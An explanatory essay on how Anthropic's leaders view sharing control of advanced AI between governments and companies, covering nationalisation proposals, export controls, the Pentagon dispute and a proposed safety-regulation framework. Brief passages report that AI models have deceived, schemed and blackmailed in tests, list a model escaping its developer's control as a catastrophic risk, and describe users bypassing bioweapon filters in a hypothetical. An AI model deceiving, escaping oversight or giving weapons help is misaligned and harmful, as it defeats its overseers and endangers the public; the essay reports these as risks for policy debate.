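# Anthropic's leaders on sharing control of advanced AI between governments and private companies

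## Why do Anthropic's leaders reject a government takeover?

Anthropic is an American company that develops the Claude family of artificial intelligence (AI) models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, oversaw research at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He left with six colleagues to start Anthropic in 2021, including his sister Daniela, who now runs the company's daily operations. When CBS's *60 Minutes* interviewed Dario in November 2025, the company was worth $183 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Bloomberg Originals profiled both siblings seven months later in *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut*.

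Dario Amodei is uneasy that private companies, including his own, are building advanced AI, but he does not want the government to take them over. Both views rest on what he expects the technology to become. "Powerful AI", a term from his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could do anything a person can do through a computer, work alone on a task for days or weeks, and operate robots or laboratory equipment, although it has no body of its own. The machines that trained it could then run millions of copies, each thinking at perhaps ten to a hundred times human speed. Amodei calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In June 2026 he thought it likely within a year or two, provided that AI kept improving with added computing power as it had for a decade. Whoever controlled such a system would hold a great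 deal of power, and he worries about who that should be.

### Forms of public control

A government can have a hand in an AI company without owning it, and a good deal of the talk about "nationalising AI" concerns arrangements that fall well short of ownership. Roughly from the lightest to the heaviest, they are:

- Regulation. The company stays private, and the law sets conditions on what it may build or release.
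- Contracts. The government buys from the company and bargains over terms, and it can punish a supplier that refuses them. Early in 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts military contractors from doing business with it, as CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* records.
- Public shareholding. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to move half the stock of the major AI companies into a sovereign wealth fund for the American people, a plan that Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) supports and would take further.
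- Compulsory direction. The owners keep the company but must do as the state tells them. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president require firms to put government orders first, and Hegseth warned during the same dispute that he could invoke it.
- Nationalisation. The state owns the company, and so decides what it researches, whom it hires and what it releases.

"Takeover" covers both nationalisation and compulsory direction. Shareholding is harder to classify, because it can mean a claim on profits or a claim on decisions. *What AI nationalization could really look like* separates the two by describing a public fund that could spread the gains from AI widely without voting shares or board seats. Views on government stakes also don't follow the usual party lines. Ma's *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (2026) reports that David Sacks,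 formerly the Trump administration's "AI czar", warned against federal stakes in AI companies, while Trump himself hinted that he liked them. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) mocks Republicans for giving the government ownership stakes after years of calling their opponents socialists.

Amodei is at the regulatory end of this range, though he wants regulation to be enforceable. Good Morning America's *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI* (2026) reports that he told ABC News the government should be able to block unsafe technology "in a narrow way". He suggests sharing the wealth through taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains, and perhaps through investment accounts for every citizen.

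### What Amodei has said

On *60 Minutes* in November 2025, Dario Amodei said that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with "a few companies" and "a few people" making the decisions about AI. Congress had then passed no law requiring developers to test their models for safety, so the companies largely regulated themselves. Amodei was calling for regulation, and Rogelberg (2026), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, notes that he counted himself among the people who should not be in charge. By February 2026 he was saying that power in his industry had become concentrated "overnight" and by accident, according to Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*.

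Bloomberg's Emily Chang asked Amodei why a government would let a private company control something as powerful as AI. Amodei called this a very serious question and said he shared the concern, but added, "I don't think the government should outright take us over." He said that earlier powerful technologies, such as nuclear weapons, the internet, GPS and mobile phones, had come from the state or begun there. With AI, the private sector had gone first and the government was "coming in late to the game". He called this "a dangerous and unstable situation" and said he would not have chosen it. He was scared of companies having the technology and also of government having it, and he asked for compulsory testing of models before release.

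Dario Amodei was less patient with talk of a government takeover. He told Bloomberg Originals that some people in Silicon Valley had treated even transparency rules as the death of innovation, then swung at the first sign of real danger to a "completely communist" position in which the government should "grab it all". He was not reacting to the US government's order giving Anthropic 90 minutes to take down two of its models, which came some weeks after the recording, dated 30 April 2026 by a photograph caption in Egypt Independent. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) treats that episode as the first real test of who holds power over AI. Daniela Amodei appears in the same programme but speaks about jobs and medicine, not public control.

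In the longer cut, Bloomberg Originals' *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei says that Anthropic exists within a free enterprise system and that there is nothing wrong with that as long as companies reduce the risks of their models. This is in slight tension with his remark that he would not have chosen private development. The two remarks are consistent if he objects only to companies building AI without a public counterweight.

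In September 2026, Amodei told CBS that the pace of AI development was a "warning sign" and said "We need to slow down" (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* (Bolt, 2026) reported that he had always found it very strange for a private company to be building AI, and that he suggested joint governance rather than sole government control.

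Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's chief rival, OpenAI, sounds more open to government control. He said in March 2026 that it had long seemed to him "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* also reports a cruder warning from the head of Palantir, a data and defence contractor, that companies which threaten white-collar jobs and then let the military down will bring nationalisation on themselves.

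### The argument

Two essays explain the reasoning behind these remarks. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei asks who might use powerful AI to seize power or hold it permanently. The tools he has in mind are fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda, and expert strategic advice from a "virtual Bismarck". He then ranks the possible culprits by their access to AI, existing political power and record of repression.

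The Chinese Communist Party comes first, because China is second only to the United States in AI and its government already runs a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies that are competitive in AI come second. Amodei wants them to have these tools, since he sees no other way to resist autocracies, but he compares them to an immune system that can turn on the body it protects. Undemocratic countries that host large datacenters come third. They mostly can't build frontier models (the most capable of their time), but they could seize the datacenters and run the models there. AI companies come fourth. They own datacenters, know the models best and reach tens or hundreds of millions of users, whom they could in principle manipulate. Amodei admits that this is "somewhat awkward" for him to say.

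AI could make even a democracy dangerous by reducing the number of people that repression requires. A ruler who wants to turn the army on citizens needs soldiers to obey, and a secret police needs officers and clerks. Some of them may refuse, and the fear of refusal restrains the ruler. With AI, a handful of people could direct an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation, which Amodei calls the problem of having too few "fingers on the button". He also argues that the US government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating the Constitution, and that people have been protected because nobody could listen to all the recordings. An AI could transcribe them and infer who is loyal.

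He also suggests that such a seizure would be hard to reverse. Defences against AI weapons and AI propaganda would need AI of comparable strength. Each generation of models also helps to build the next, so whoever is ahead may extend their lead until nobody can catch up. If both points are right, whoever first had sole control of powerful AI might keep it.

These concerns apply to companies as well as governments. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei notes that companies have captured governments or acted like governments themselves, citing the American Gilded Age and the East India Company. He concludes that AI will soon be so capable that "it cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and that both need checks. For companies, these include regulation and unusual internal structures such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, because he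 thinks ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders, is unlikely to be enough.

One can infer a more specific reason to oppose a takeover by combining two entries in the January ranking. Amodei writes that AI companies mainly lack "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state". A state already has these, and nationalisation would add what it currently lacks, the models and the people who understand them.

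*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* finds it odd that Amodei treats the Chinese Communist Party as a reason to help build American weapons while conceding that Chinese citizens are its most likely victims. That objection bears more on his foreign policy than on ownership. For ownership, the doubtful step in his ranking is placing companies below democratic governments. He argues that most of what a company would need to do to seize power is illegal or would look very suspicious. This is true only while a government is strong and informed enough to enforce the law against the company.

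### Public ownership with divided powers

If the argument is right, nobody should control powerful AI alone. That does not by itself mean a regulated private company is safer than a publicly owned one, because a public body need not answer to one person. Legislatures have set up central banks, courts and broadcasters that the head of government cannot simply command.

Amodei's proposals suggest that he believes in such arrangements. For autonomous weapons, which the state would certainly own, he suggests that judges or a legal review panel might hold an "off switch", and that branches of government other than the executive should take part in oversight. If divided powers can restrain a publicly owned drone army, they might also restrain a publicly owned laboratory. Social ownership also doesn't require a single owner. Peter Dorman, in Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes*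 (2026), proposes purpose trusts, which would hold AI for various stated public purposes and put those ahead of profit. Different trusts could pursue different priorities at the same time. Most of Amodei's objections to a takeover don't apply to a plan like that.

Given his premises, private ownership has two advantages. First, a state that owns the laboratory has to inspect itself, whereas a regulator overseeing a private company has no product of its own to defend. Second, a private supplier can refuse an order and go to court over it, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The value of this second advantage depends on how far the government tolerates refusal. An administration that can have a company's models withdrawn in an hour and a half has considerable control without owning any shares, and Axios observes that leaving such decisions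 to governments could mean secretive choices with little public approval.

The strength of Amodei's argument also depends on who would take over. A trust or an independent public laboratory would need legislation, and Amodei himself complains that Congress can take several years to act, while a president with emergency powers could move in days. A quick takeover would therefore most likely come from the executive and leave few people in control, and his argument against that is strong. It is much weaker against a slower form of public ownership in which more people share control, and he hasn't offered a separate argument against that.

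### The case for nationalisation

The journalist Spencer Ackerman argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that AI is a weapon of mass destruction, and that a society cannot leave such a weapon with oligarchs when people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives depend on it. He harshly criticises Anthropic's proposal that regulators should block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, which he reads as permission to harm up to 50. That reading is uncharitable, since a threshold for an exceptional federal power doesn't legalise harm below it. But Amodei comes close to sharing the premise that AI is a weapon. He has said that some of the first companies to try Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding security flaws, called it a "super weapon" and begged him not to release it.

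Anthropic then chose which organisations could use Mythos. Chang asked why anyone should be comfortable with that, and Amodei replied that the company had a specific worry about cybersecurity, was being as open as it could, and might not decide perfectly. This is a very clear case of a private company deciding who can use a dangerous technology. Amodei does not defend it as a permanent arrangement, and to answer Ackerman he would have to say that law should replace the company's discretion while the technology stays privately owned.

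In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) insists that he means expropriation, not a rescue for investors, and describes AI as an enterprise "embedding itself within the Security State". That is a reason to distrust the companies, but also to hesitate before giving their models to that state. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) raises a related doubt from the left, that if employers designed AI to cheapen labour and concentrate power, changing its owner does not change its purpose.

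Another argument for public ownership is about incentives. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders note that the founders of both companies started out fearing what corporations would do with AI, and argue that the market then co-opted them too. They say public models could follow democratic values instead of profit. Amodei replies that Anthropic chose a business that mostly fits its values, selling to other companies. Yet he told Bloomberg Originals that withholding Mythos had hurt the company "enormously commercially", and that such caution is very hard for a firm that isn't in the lead. If so, restraint depends on market position, which is close to what Schneier and Sanders say. That supports at least binding rules for every company. It supports public ownership only if a government racing against China would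 feel less pressure than a company racing against OpenAI, and Amodei's own account of the race with China gives little reason to think so.

### The case against state control

Adam Thierer argues from the other side in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He says every major technological revolution, especially in information technology, eventually brings calls for far-reaching political control, always on much the same grounds: safety, security, jobs, and sharing the wealth. He objects to central management as well as ownership, so his argument may apply to Amodei's regulator as well as Ackerman's confiscation.

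In the June essay, Amodei agrees that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that laws written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have imposed pointless duties while missing the real risks. He says this is why Anthropic asked only for transparency at first. He thinks the evidence has changed since then. Mythos found 271 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser alone, and he now compares AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful and privately made but can kill large numbers of people. Thierer's pattern is a good reason to be suspicious of the call for control, since people make it every time. But the call could still be right this time, and few people regret that governments took charge of nuclear weapons.

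Amodei's historical argument supports his position less well than his comparison with aircraft does. Not every powerful technology began with the state. Private firms did most of the early work on mobile phones, and private inventors built the first aeroplanes. Those examples help him, because the United States made flying safe without owning the aircraft makers. The East India Company is less helpful. Parliament began to regulate it in 1773 and took over its rule of India in 1858, and Indians had no more say afterwards than before.

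Amodei may also reject a takeover only for now. He says that the comparison with aircraft suits "the current stage", but that the most powerful systems may soon look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", a threat to humanity and not only to public safety. State ownership of such materials has an American precedent. The federal government owned all the fissionable material in the country from 1946 until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964. For that later stage of AI, Amodei mentions only "more aggressive regulatory measures" and doesn't say whether they could include a takeover.

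## Why do they want democracies to lead in AI, and what limits do they set on them?

Amodei does not trust any government with sole control of powerful AI, but he wants democratic governments to have the technology before others do. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed an "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in AI, even if only a temporary one.

### From entente to coalition

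In the 2024 version, the democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, scale up quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment away from their adversaries. They would then use AI to become militarily superior, while offering a share of its benefits to any country that supported them. Amodei compared the offer to "Atoms for Peace", the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accepted, the adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off taking the same bargain than fighting a stronger enemy. He thought the result might be an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

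By June 2026, Amodei had developed this into something like terms of membership. Members would share chips and equipment freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would adopt compatible safety rules, so that companies did not face different rules in each country, and might harmonise their approval of medicines so that drugs discovered with AI reached patients sooner. They would help each other through waves of unemployment and defend each other, jointly producing enough drones, cyberdefences and classified computing power. Every member would also have to reject AI-powered repression and keep legal safeguards against it at home. Less democratic countries could join later if they met the standards, and ideally the whole world would.

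Amodei says each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, which is hard to reconcile with a rule about how members treat their citizens. Presumably a country that broke the rule would lose access to the shared chips. He doesn't say who would decide that, or what would happen if the offender were the United States, whose companies design most of the best chips. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that he would prefer a coalition to the United States acting alone, but that it needs more international cooperation "than we currently seem to want to make".

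### Why a lead would matter

The argument for democracies to lead in AI is that a lead could become permanent, because each generation of models helps to build the next. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that AI was already writing much of the code at Anthropic, which was speeding up work on the next models. He thought a model might be able to build its successor by itself in only one or two years.

He expects the military consequences to be enormous. In his June essay he imagines a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million working on military strategy, 10 million on weapons research, and so on. He suggests that a nation three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines.

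He argued more modestly to Patel that all governments will probably get powerful AI eventually, but that there may be a critical window in which one side has a large advantage. That side might, for instance, be able to see into every computer system that lacks an equally advanced defence. Countries would then negotiate, openly or tacitly, about the rules of the new world, and Amodei wants democracies to be "holding the stronger hand" when they do. This argument is much easier to believe than one that requires a permanent lead, because the lead only has to last long enough to bargain with.

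Patel asked why the United States and China shouldn't both have a country of geniuses. Amodei replied that nuclear deterrence is stable because each side knows what a war would do to it, whereas with AI each side might think it had a 90% chance of winning. He said both could believe this and fight, even though they couldn't both be right. He also worried that an authoritarian state with powerful AI might become very hard to displace.

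One objection to Amodei's point about stability is that China's leaders would have a reason to act early if they expected to fall behind for good. Amodei acknowledged a related danger when he told Patel that a commitment to overthrow every authoritarian government would provoke those governments into destabilising actions now. A commitment to gain an unbeatable lead over them could have a similar effect.

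### Export controls

Amodei wants democracies to get the lead mainly through export controls, laws that stop companies from selling advanced chips and chip-making machines to named countries. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he calls blocking these sales perhaps the most important action available. He argues that chips are the greatest bottleneck in building powerful AI and that China is several years behind in making the best ones in quantity. He expects powerful AI to arrive within those same years, so even a few years' delay could decide who gets it first.

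The controls are also part of his plan for safety. He does not believe that democracies can simply stop building AI, because autocracies would carry on. But if a chip shortage slows the autocracies, democracies can use the extra time to build AI more carefully and still finish first.

Opponents of the controls say America wins when the world runs on American technology. Amodei compares this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. He told Patel that almost everyone in Congress agrees with the case for controls, "and we sell the chips because there's so much money riding on it". In June he credited the existing controls with much of America's lead and called for stricter ones, coordinated with allies. He also has a commercial interest in the controls, which hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

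Patel pressed Amodei on the harm to ordinary Chinese people. The West has traded with China since the 1970s despite its authoritarian government, and more than a billion people have become much richer. Amodei answered that democracies could sell cures for diseases to authoritarian countries while refusing them chips and datacentres. He expects AI to make growth easy, and thinks policy should focus on political freedom and the distribution of wealth, which will be harder to achieve. His answer is fair if growth becomes easy everywhere, including in countries denied the chips.

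### Is the race worth winning?

The physicist Max Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, argues that the entente is a "suicide race". Unlike in an ordinary arms race, he says, both sides lose whichever finishes first, because researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He argues that an American push for the lead practically guarantees a Chinese one, and that both sides will then cut corners.

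Tegmark wants governments to pursue "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and use for specific goals, at full speed under safety standards like those for drugs and aircraft. Developers of AGI would have to give quantitative guarantees first, as builders of nuclear reactors do. He thinks China and the United States would each adopt such standards without needing to trust each other, because neither wants its own companies to lose control of a machine. They could then press the rest of the world to follow.

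Amodei doesn't accept that loss of control is the likely outcome. In his January essay he writes that the pessimists mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. Their theory is that an AI will pursue one goal single-mindedly and so seek power, but Anthropic's researchers found that models are psychologically messier, with a range of humanlike personas learned from human writing. He still considers the risk real, since models have deceived, schemed and blackmailed in tests, and he admits that some faults might appear only after testing.

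So Amodei and Tegmark disagree mostly about probabilities. As a commenter on Tegmark's post pointed out, whether people find the entente attractive depends on whether they fear lasting authoritarianism more than loss of control. Amodei's best reply to Tegmark is that export controls are supposed to create spare time, but that time only helps if somebody uses it. American companies are racing against each other as well as against China, and export controls don't slow the race among them. Amodei's call in September 2026 to slow down suggests that the companies had not been using the time.

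*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an article in the left-wing magazine *Current Affairs*, objects to the category of "democracies". It argues that autocracy is an internal matter and that other countries should fear aggression instead. By that measure, it considers the United States far more dangerous than China, citing Vietnam, the wars after 2001 and the recent seizure of Venezuela's president. It also discusses the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive preparations look like aggression to another, and notes that the alliance blocs before the First World War, one of them called the Entente, turned a local conflict into a general one.

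Amodei has a partial answer. He told Patel that his quarrel is with governments, not their people, and that he does not want democracies to take complete control. Under the June terms, countries are also judged partly by their conduct, since a less democratic state can qualify and every member has to renounce repression. Internal repression also matters to outsiders if AI could make it permanent. But the magazine's main point still stands, because the conditions of membership concern how a government treats its own citizens. Nothing in them would stop a member from using its superior AI to attack a country outside the coalition, and the mutual-defence clause might oblige the other members to help with the consequences.

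### Limits on democratic governments

Amodei says democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He considers domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda wholly illegitimate. He finds fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, a harder case. He thinks democracies may need them against an invader such as Russia in Ukraine, but urges great caution because machines might not refuse unlawful orders.

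In his June essay, he proposes writing these limits into law. Besides the judicial "off switch" for autonomous weapons, he wants to ban their use inside the country by both the police and the army. He would close what he calls the data broker loophole, which lets American agencies buy records they might otherwise need a warrant to collect, and then analyse them in bulk. He also wants anyone facing regulatory or legal action by the government to have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them.

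Congress has not enacted these proposals. In the meantime, the limits on the military's use of Claude were mostly those Anthropic wrote into its contracts.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic allowed military users some things that it forbids to commercial customers, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The prohibition relied on written terms alone, because Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do or switch the model off. Judge Rita Lin set out this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

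In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he said AI had made things possible "that existing law was not written to address". He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

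On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Hegseth met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

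Before the deadline, at 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

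The government argues that elected officials should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and said that the decision did not belong to "unelected tech executives". Joel Thayer (2026) makes a more measured argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He says a supplier may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the military faces operational uncertainty when a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses. As an example, Michael testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic apparently meant this as flexibility, but it would require the military to get a company executive's approval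 during an operation.

Anthropic answers that it never claimed a say in particular operations. Amodei wrote on 26 February that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". On this view, the company was only declining to sell its product for two purposes, and the Pentagon could buy from somebody else. Hegseth had told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

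That makes the charge of a veto hard to defend, but it also shows that a single company's limits restrain a government only until it changes supplier. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater".

Both sides accepted that the military must obey the law. They disagreed about practices that are lawful now mainly because nobody could carry them out at scale when legislators wrote the rules. Thayer and Hegseth are right that a company is poorly suited to decide whether to allow these practices. But permitting "all lawful uses" leaves that decision to the executive branch, which would be doing the surveillance. Amodei's June proposals would have Congress decide, which answers the objection about unelected company executives.

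### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court in Washington, D.C., that the case there concerned the designation under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. The California case concerned an older procurement law, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors.

In California, Lin blocked the measures provisionally in March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. The older law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system, and it does not let the secretary forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with a supplier. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining reason was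 that it did not trust Anthropic, because the company had criticised it in the press. Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The Washington court, by contrast, declined in April to suspend the designation, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported. Its judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with the Pentagon during an active war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges dwelt on how unpredictable AI is, and one called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic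 Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and authorised by contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press).

This fear has some basis, since Anthropic does train principles into its models, and Amodei told Patel that Claude mostly follows instructions but is unwilling to do certain things. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it, and Anthropic can't alter it afterwards. The government's own behaviour also makes the fear look less than urgent. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the supposedly dangerous product, and, according to news reports that Lin cited, the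 National Security Agency began deploying Mythos in April.

The administration was divided. In early September, Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the Pentagon was keeping the ban despite remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

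The request was still pending on 20 November, when Samuel Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Going into December 2026, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but Lin's judgment against the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic still stood.

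## What powers would the government have over AI companies?

Instead of a takeover, Amodei proposes a law that would let the government stop a private company from releasing a dangerous model. He came to this position gradually, and until 2026 Anthropic mostly asked for laws requiring companies to disclose what they were doing.

### From disclosure to binding rules

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. In July Anthropic asked for amendments, mainly to narrow the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of the changes, and in August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed it. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei says he had "mixed feelings" about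 the bill because a law written so early might require the wrong things.

He had seen this happen with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for testing and safeguarding its models. If Anthropic commits itself to a rigid list of requirements, he writes, items that matter very little can take up 95% of the work, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing from the list. Changing a law is much harder than revising a company policy.

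In its March 2025 suggestions for the Trump administration's national AI Action Plan, Anthropic asked the government to build up its own ability to test models for national security risks and to tighten export controls on chips. It did not ask for the government to have the power to block models. A few months later, a Senate draft proposed barring states from passing AI laws for ten years. Amodei objected that AI was moving too fast for such a long freeze, and asked instead for a national rule requiring developers to publish their testing methods, safety measures and release criteria, as CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported. The leading companies were already publishing much of this, but no federal law required them to continue. Anthropic then supported state laws of the same kind: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and, in early 2026, SB 315 in Illinois.

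By June 2026, Amodei thought the risks were definite enough to justify binding rules. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic says found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. This is strong evidence of danger in cybersecurity, but for biological weapons and AI systems acting on their own, the essay says only that serious risks may soon follow. Anthropic was now asking for the government to have the power to act before harm occurs, a power it had tried to narrow in 2024, and it was still relying on a forecast for most of the risks.

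### What the framework requires

Anthropic (2026) published the details in its Advanced AI Framework, alongside the essay. The rules would apply only to a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 computing operations, a level that GPT-4 had probably passed by 2023. The developer must also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up below both financial thresholds would be exempt, however large its models. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and that lawmakers might then need a threshold based on what a model can do.

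The framework covers four kinds of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. It recommends defining "catastrophic risk" in line with SB 53, where the term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

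Developers would test their models for all four risks and publish the results when they release a substantially more capable model. They would also publish a report on the overall risk from their models at least every six months. This report would include models the company uses only internally, if they are substantially riskier than the ones it sells. Internal models matter because a company may use its best model to build the next one long before customers see it. Developers would have 15 days to tell the government about a serious incident, such as the theft of a model.

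An independent evaluator would see each developer's unredacted risk report, test its most capable models and publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the company about the level of risk. Companies might look for the most lenient evaluator, so the framework suggests that the government rate evaluators and perhaps assign the best ones at random. It also suggests paying evaluators from a common fund, and says that a government body might eventually do the evaluations itself.

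An agency would be able to seek fines for failing to test, publish or report, and these would grow with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue. For the power to block or deter unsafe models, the framework lists four violations that could justify action:

1. The company has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
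3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the work properly.
4. The company's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that a model in use poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with its safeguards.

### A biological-weapons case

Suppose a company has released a model with filters meant to stop it from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The company's latest report rates the remaining risk as low. The evaluator tests the model and finds that a moderately skilled user can bypass the filters and get help that would make a deadly pathogen much easier to produce. The evaluator then publishes a review concluding that a significant risk of catastrophe remains.

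This is the fourth violation. The agency can seek a fine and try to stop the company from releasing further covered models until it corrects the problem. In an extreme case, it can also seek to restrict access to the model already in use. The agency can take these steps without waiting for an attack or persuading the company that the evaluator is right.

The framework offers lawmakers several ways to stop the agency from abusing these powers. One is to make it go to court for every remedy. The dangerous model might then stay in use during the case, so the framework would allow a fast-tracked case, or a temporary order that lapses if the court does not uphold it. The safeguards also include a duty to treat developers consistently, so the company could defend itself by showing that the agency had ignored a rival whose model was just as capable and no better protected. If the company improved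 its filters and the evaluator found that they worked, the ban would no longer be justified.

Another safeguard, which the framework calls "cabined discretion", would bar the agency from seeking any remedy based on its own assessment of risk. For example, an evaluator might rate a model's risk as low while the agency's scientists disagreed, perhaps because they had seen secret intelligence about a terrorist group. The agency could check whether the evaluator was qualified, disinterested and given enough time and access. If so, and if the company had filed its reports, the agency could not fine the company for the risk or restrict the model.

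This option would make it much harder for an administration to invent a danger to punish a company it disliked. But it would let a private evaluator make the decisive judgment, and tempt the agency to attack the evaluator's credentials when it really disagreed about the biology. If a government body took over as evaluator, as the framework also suggests, companies would lose most of this protection, because the government's own finding would count as a violation.

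### A demand or a menu?

The essay supports a power to block models more firmly than the framework does. Amodei writes that frontier models, like aircraft, should have to pass testing, and that a release "should be blocked or reversed" if the model does not meet high safety standards. The framework firmly recommends the reports, the evaluators and the fines for not complying with those requirements, but it lists the blocking power under "possible approaches". It says the remedies and safeguards can be "mixed and matched", and it lets lawmakers begin with a lighter version. Its phrase "block or deter" might also cover a law that only fined companies, since fines might deter them.

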